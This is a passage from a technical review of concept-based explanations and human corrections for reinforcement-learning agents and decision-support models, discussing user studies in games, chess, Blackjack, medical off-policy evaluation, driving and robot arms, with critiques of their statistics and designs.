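To link moves to sentences, the researchers trained two networks together. One turns the positions before and after a move into a short list of numbers, $s_i$, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length, $e_i$. Training minimises

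$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\|s_i - e_i\| - y_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. If the two lists are 0.2 apart, a correct pair adds 0.04 to the sum and an incorrect pair adds 0.64. Training therefore pulls correct pairs together and pushes incorrect pairs towards a distance of 1. To explain a new move, the system picks the nearest sentence.

The same system can help train an agent. After each move, it finds the nearest sentence and gives a bonus for the concepts in it: 1 for three in a row or control of the centre, 5 for blocking a win, and 10 for winning. A Connect 4 agent with these bonuses reached a similar win rate to an agent without them in about 200,000 fewer training steps, although the system chose the wrong sentence about 14% of the time. In Lunar Lander, the agent did about as well as with the game's usual reward, which is unsurprising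 because the researchers had taken the concepts from that reward.

The user studies included 75 beginners at Connect 4 and 105 at Lunar Lander, in groups of 15. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent play with one type of explanation, and then played three more scored games. The table shows the average change in score.

| Explanation of the expert's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
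|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action and how its value compares with the alternatives | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts chosen by the system | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| True concepts | 0.26 | not tested |
| Concepts, urgent ones only | not tested | 0.03 |
| Concepts, repeated patterns grouped | not tested | 0.10 |
| Concepts, urgent ones only and grouped | not tested | 0.16 |

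In Connect 4, people who saw the system's concepts improved significantly more than those who saw the action, its value or no explanation. The full list of concepts was accurate but did not help in Lunar Lander, apparently because the agent acts so often that nearly every step has the same explanation: the action brings the lander closer to the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. Only the version that left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated patterns was significantly better than the three simpler conditions.

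The Connect 4 result is less impressive than it looks, because the score was the average bonus per move, with the same bonuses used to train the agent. A player who had read about "center dominance" and then played in the centre gained points even if they lost. The concept explanations therefore described what the score rewarded, and comparing how often each group won would have been a fairer test.

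The study also provides little evidence about whether people understood the agent. The explanations come from a separate network, which learned from rules that people wrote. If a move blocks an opponent's win, the explanation can mention the block whether or not the agent chose the move for that reason. The researchers didn't tell participants that the expert was a program. Participants were poor judges of their own progress, since people in every group, including those who saw no explanation, tended to believe they had improved.

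### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former holders of world championship titles. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the journal version of the chess study described earlier.

Each player received puzzles for three or four of the concepts the researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. The players solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and then solved a new set. Each set usually had four puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two sets at random and never showed the players a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

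| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be right if the second set had contained 16 puzzles. Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

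In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested moving a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation, but the result is less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

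The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have improved because the first set of puzzles taught them to look for strange moves, regardless of the concept behind them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final test.

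The study is good evidence that these four players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of this kind, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. Because AlphaZero's move counted as the correct answer, the test measures how well players predict the agent as well as how well they play chess. These abilities are hard to separate when the agent is much stronger than the person. If an agent is often wrong, learning to predict it would not make someone a better player.

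### People editing concepts

To correct an agent, a person must notice that a concept is wrong and know the right value. In two recent studies, people could edit the concepts of a program that gives advice.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran separate studies with 12 people trained in dermatology and 104 people playing Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 points without going over. The Blackjack program predicted concepts such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, and used them to suggest a move. Some players could change the concepts with sliders and see whether the suggestion changed.

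People used the sliders much less than an automatic corrector would. Of the 52 Blackjack players who had them, 23 made edits. Their 243 edits affected only about 60 moves in 728 games. The researchers classified two thirds of the edits as exploring or expressing uncertainty rather than correcting an error, and only 29 edits changed the suggested move. Seven of the 12 dermatology experts made edits.

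Concepts brought people's choices closer to the program's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Furby and colleagues also found that edits often increased people's trust in the program, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. People needed several interactions to understand how the program made decisions, so they might become better at correcting an agent with practice.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the larger study, with 705 participants across two tasks. In the first task, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The program gave the wrong answer for two of every ten emails, and its six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". People judged 76% of the emails correctly without help, 81% when they saw only the program's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. Letting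 people edit the concepts did not raise the figure further, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not significant.

However, the concepts helped people notice mistakes. When the program was wrong, people who could see but not edit its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. An overall average can hide this benefit, because most of the program's answers were correct.

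In the second task, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". This task was less familiar, but its concepts were more objective. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts, and especially the ability to edit them, can make people more accurate than an unexplained answer does. They found this benefit only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people actively used the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret, since people who choose to use the controls may also be more careful in general.

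### When the corrector makes mistakes

*Measuring What Matters* uses simulated correctors to study how much correctors' mistakes matter. In its main task, a program classifies pictures of fictional robots into two types from the shapes of their body parts. With an ideal set of concepts, an ordinary bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate. The table shows the model's accuracy after at most one correction per picture.

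| Corrector | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| Perfect | 91.8% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |

The simulated expert's corrections improved the program a little over half as much as perfect corrections did. The language model's corrections made it slightly worse, although the model was about as accurate as the expert overall. A corrector can do more harm than good if it is nearly always right about details that matter little but often wrong about the body part that determines the decision. No real people took part, and each picture required only one decision.

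Corrections also take effort. In another of the benchmark's tasks, a model uses 27 concepts to check whether completed Sudoku puzzles are valid, and sets aside the puzzles it is unsure about. With blurry pictures, one type of model handled 39.6% of the puzzles alone. When a simulated person checked all the concepts of every puzzle set aside, the model could handle 66.3%. But after subtracting the work of checking, the researchers found a saving in work of only 26.5%, less than with no corrections. The results varied considerably between runs, but they show why an operator may do better to check a few concepts than all of them.

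### Correcting an agent through an episode

No published study appears to have had people edit a reinforcement-learning agent's concepts throughout an episode, under time pressure, and measured whether the episode went as intended. The blackjack study comes closest, since a game can last up to seven moves and each card the player takes affects the next decision. But its program learned from a strategy guide rather than from reward, and it only advised the player, so a bad edit could do harm only if the player followed the new suggestion. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people supervising a robot intervened during a task, but not by editing concepts.

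The simulated corrections described earlier therefore remain the main evidence about repeated edits, but a person would need time to make such corrections. If checking DoorKey's twelve concepts takes ten seconds, checking them at all 200 steps would take about 33 minutes. Unlike a simulated agent, a moving robot often can't wait for these checks. The person may also be unable to see a concept's true value, for example when the door is out of view.

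An episode could also make some corrections easier by showing the operator their effects. Participants in the email and bird studies never found out whether their answers were right, but an operator who sets "door open" to true and then watches the agent walk into a closed door learns at once that the edit was wrong.

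## Tests in medicine, resource allocation and household tasks

An operator can see what an edit does only if the agent's actions change what happens next. Recorded data contains only what followed someone else's actions, so it can't show the edit's effects. A simulator responds to the agent's actions, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. Testing on a live system shows the effects most directly, but is more expensive and riskier. Researchers have used all three to test concepts that come from a profession or a physical task.

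### Estimating a treatment policy from hospital records

A hospital may want to know how patients would do under a new treatment policy without trying it on them. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy, $\pi_e$, from records made under another, $\pi_b$, such as the doctors' usual practice. A standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each patient's recorded return by a weight and averages the results:

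$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Patients count for more if the new policy would have been more likely than their doctors to choose the treatments they received. Suppose doctors give a drug 10% of the time in some state and the new policy gives it 50% of the time. Each time a patient receives the drug in that state, their weight is multiplied by 5. Ten such decisions give a weight of almost ten million, so a few patients can largely determine the estimate. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the variance of these estimates grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

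*Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation* (Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo, 2024) replaces the state $s_t$ in this formula with a concept $c_t$, which groups similar states together. Suppose "low blood pressure" covers two equally common states. Doctors give the drug 10% of the time in state A and 50% of the time in state B, so they treat 30% of the group. If the new policy treats half the patients in each state, the factor for a treated patient is now 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, in both states. Multiplying the factors for ten such decisions gives a weight of about 165.

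The grouping causes errors if the patients in a group respond differently. Suppose the drug is worth 1 in state A and nothing in state B, and leaving a patient untreated is worth nothing. For a single decision, the new policy's true average value is 0.25, but the concept-based estimate averages about 0.08, because the records contain five times as many treated patients from state B as from state A and a shared weight can't correct for that. Majumdar and colleagues state a theorem that their estimates are unbiased if every action has some chance of occurring under both policies. That condition holds in this example, so the theorem must need a further assumption, such as that patients with the same concept value respond alike.

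In their experiments in a simulated grid world with wind, the concept-based estimates had slightly higher bias but much lower variance, and their mean squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller. The medical test used recorded data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The concept combined 15 measurements, such as lactate and urine output, each sorted into ten levels. The new policy used more vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The variance was about ten times lower than with ordinary states, but the researchers had no outcomes from patients treated under the new policy, so they couldn't measure the bias or tell whether the estimate was more accurate.

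Majumdar and colleagues also suggest changing or removing the concepts that contribute most to the variance. This changes the estimate of a policy, not anyone's treatment. Choosing edits by variance is risky, because putting every patient in a single group could make the variance very low but the estimate badly wrong. In the later paper *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards*, Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo try to reduce the variance without adding bias. They use reward shaping of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell analysed to build correction terms that average to zero.

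### Driving on recorded video

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) used a concept bottleneck to predict a car's steering angle and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The data came from two collections of recorded drives, Comma2k19 and NuScenes, and the errors were competitive with those of ordinary networks.

In a recording, the next frame shows the view from where the human driver went, whatever the model predicted. A model that always steers slightly too far left therefore keeps receiving frames from the middle of the lane. On a real road it would drift, and its errors could accumulate as Ross and colleagues described.

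Driving systems can be tested on recordings (*open-loop*) or in a setting where the car's actions affect what it sees next (*closed-loop*). *NeuroNCAP* (2024) cites earlier evidence that open-loop results do not necessarily correlate with driving quality. It therefore provides a simulator that moves the car after each decision and generates realistic images from the new position. *Closing the Loop* (2025) raises the similar question of whether small gains in motion-prediction accuracy make a car drive better.

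The concept-bottleneck results show that named concepts carry enough information to predict a driver's behaviour fairly well, but not whether correcting a concept would improve the driving. In VLADriveBench's closed-loop test, edits calling for acceleration made a simulated car slightly slower, which is a reason not to assume that corrections would help.

### Allocating monitors and heat warnings with written rules

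Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, put a written rule, instead of a list of concepts, between the state and the action. They tested the method on three simulated problems. In two of them, a maternity unit has five wearable monitors, and a new mother who needs one arrives at every step. When all five are in use, the agent must choose which mother loses hers. If a monitored mother's vital signs become abnormal, the simulator moves them towards normal 70% of the time, to represent staff responding to an alert. One of these two problems is based on data from a hospital in Uganda and the other on MIMIC-III. In the third problem, the agent decides when to issue a limited number of public heat warnings, which lose their effect if issued too close together.

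Each decision has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini in the main experiments, reads a description of the state and writes five candidate rules.
2. A small network compares the rules with the state and picks one.
3. The language model chooses an action based on that rule and then writes an explanation.
4. The language model answers three yes-or-no questions about the rule, such as whether it is enough to work out the best action. The share of "yes" answers is added to the reward.

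Reinforcement learning trains only the small network in the second step. One example rule is to issue a heat warning if at least three warnings remain and the heat index is above 105 °F.

After 2,000 training steps, the method earned more reward on all three problems than a PPO agent trained for the same number of steps. It also did better than the same language model reasoning step by step without a trained selector. A PPO agent trained for 100,000 steps did better on both monitor problems but worse on heat warnings. The comparison at 2,000 steps favours the rule-based agent, because it starts with a language model's general knowledge of medicine and weather and PPO starts with none. That knowledge doesn't explain the whole result, because the agent did worse when the language model wrote and followed rules without the trained selector, and when it selected among free-form thoughts instead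 of rules.

When Tec and colleagues removed the extra reward for clear rules in the heat-warning problem, the task reward stayed about the same or rose slightly, which suggests that asking for clear rules did little harm to performance. The language model that judged the rules rated them less specific and less useful for predicting the best action once the extra reward was gone. It always answered "yes" to the third question, whether the rule was consistent with the action, so the answers were uninformative.

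In a survey of 40 people, most preferred the rule-based agent's explanations to the step-by-step agent's. In 42.4% of responses on the Ugandan problem, people marked the step-by-step explanation as containing invented information, and far fewer marked the rule-based one. The survey didn't test whether people could predict or correct the agent. The language model also writes each explanation after choosing the action, so people may like an explanation that doesn't give the real reason for the action.

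The work was purely simulated, according to the paper's ethics statement, although the abstract refers to "real-world scenarios". The glucose test was also purely simulated.

### Editing a rule compared with editing a concept

Editing a concept changes the agent's description of the situation, whereas editing a rule changes what the agent should do. For example, an official may want to save a warning for later when the heat index is 107 °F. If the agent used concepts, the official could set "heat index above 105" to false, but every part of the policy that uses that concept would then receive false information. If the agent used a rule, the official could raise its threshold from 105 to 110 and leave the description accurate. Editing the rule is therefore better when the agent has the facts right but the wrong priorities, and editing the concept is better when the agent has misread the temperature.

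Written rules also have weaknesses as controls. The language model writes a new set of rules at every step, so an edited rule lasts for one decision unless the operator keeps reinserting it. The rule is also not a strict bottleneck, because the model receives the full state description and its own earlier reasoning when it chooses the action, and so could depart from the edited rule.

Some rules are also ambiguous. One favours taking monitors from patients who have worn them for the shortest time and have stable vital signs. It doesn't specify how to choose between a very stable patient who has worn a monitor for hours and a less stable patient who has just received one. Tec and colleagues did not test edited rules, so it is unclear how reliably an edit would change who gets a monitor.

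### Removing a moka pot from a predicted image

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* places the concepts inside a world model for a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. At each step, the network uses the camera image and its memory of earlier steps to predict which objects are present. Separate parts of the agent then take these concepts and a residual channel as input to predict the image, predict the reward and choose the action.

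The concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average in recorded demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. This figure is hard to judge on its own, because a network that always predicted "absent" would be 90% accurate for an object that appears in one scene out of ten.

In one demonstration, turning off the concept "moka pot" removed the pot from the predicted image. This is good evidence that the image predictor uses the concept, but it doesn't show that the arm would act differently. The part that chooses the action has its own weights and also receives the residual, which may still encode where the pot is. The arm could still reach for the pot even though it is missing from the predicted image. To test control over the action, a researcher would need to give the arm a task that requires picking up the pot, turn off the concept, and see whether the arm stops reaching.

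The concepts did help the agent adapt to some new tasks. It adapted more efficiently than agents with the same bottleneck but no concept labels when the target object changed or when another object blocked the arm's path. When only the starting positions changed, the agents performed similarly, probably because the concepts recorded which objects were present but not where they were.

### Choosing a robot's skills with a tree of concepts

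Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, used concepts to choose the actions of a physical robot arm in four household tasks. The tasks were storing groceries, heating bread in a microwave, preparing a cola and brewing coffee by hand. Each is a sequence of 7 to 11 skills, such as "open the fridge". The arm had learned the skills by reinforcement learning with human help, but the part that chooses among them learned from an expert's choices.

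A language model proposed yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers removed the unclear ones. To save queries, GPT-5.1 then labelled only the first of every 50 training frames, and the other 49 received the same labels. A small network learned to give each concept a value between 0 and 1, and a decision tree learned to choose the skill from these values. In three of the tasks, a typical decision took only three or four comparisons.

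The main measure is the *completion rate*, the share of the sequence that the method gets right before its first wrong choice. The table shows averages over five training runs. "With memory" means the method also had information from the previous step.

| Method | Groceries | Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model choosing directly, with memory | 43% | 68% | 20% | 5% |
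| Same concepts, linear classifier, with memory | 100% | 80% | 87% | 18% |
| ConceptTree, with memory | 95% | 85% | 95% | 37% |
| ConceptTree, without memory | 96% | 36% | 78% | 23% |

Memory matters most when the robot heats the bread. The microwave is closed with the bread inside both before and after the robot turns it on, so a single image may not show whether to press the switch or open the door. The robot can tell from the previous step's concepts, because it should press the switch if the door was open one step earlier and open the door if it was closed.

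These rates measure skill choices, not finished tasks. When a method chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot carry out the correct skill instead. The camera images were real, but a wrong choice never affected what the robot saw next. The rates also leave out failures in carrying out a skill. Wen and colleagues report that skills can succeed more than 90% of the time. If each skill succeeded exactly 90% of the time and failures were independent, nine in a row would all succeed only 39% of the time.

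The training may also have encouraged leakage. Besides the concept loss, it included a loss that rewarded concept values for predicting the right skill. With deeper trees, raising this loss's weight from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate for coffee from 44% to 80%. For cola, the same change reduced the best rate from 90% to 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a high weight can distort the concepts. Since the tree takes unrounded values as input, it could also use any extra information that this loss puts into them.

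The paper shows a corrected decision from each task. In the bread task, the bread was inside the microwave, but "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave. Setting the value to 1 changed the choice to closing it, which was correct. To find the concept to edit, the researchers compared the tree's path with the nearest path that led to the correct skill and looked at the test where the two split. This is quick, but someone has to know the correct skill first. The method could also select a concept whose value is right, if the error lies in the tree.

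These are selected examples of single decisions, with no success rate and no test of what the robot would do afterwards. They are weaker evidence of control than the tag games, in which corrected concepts guided physical robots for a whole game, or the tests that edited a robot arm's activations while it moved.

A tree also lets the operator edit either a concept or a rule. Lowering the threshold from 0.578 to 0.55 would have corrected the same decision, but it would also affect every later decision that reached that test. The operator would not have to repeat the correction, but the robot could also close the microwave when the bread is still on the counter.
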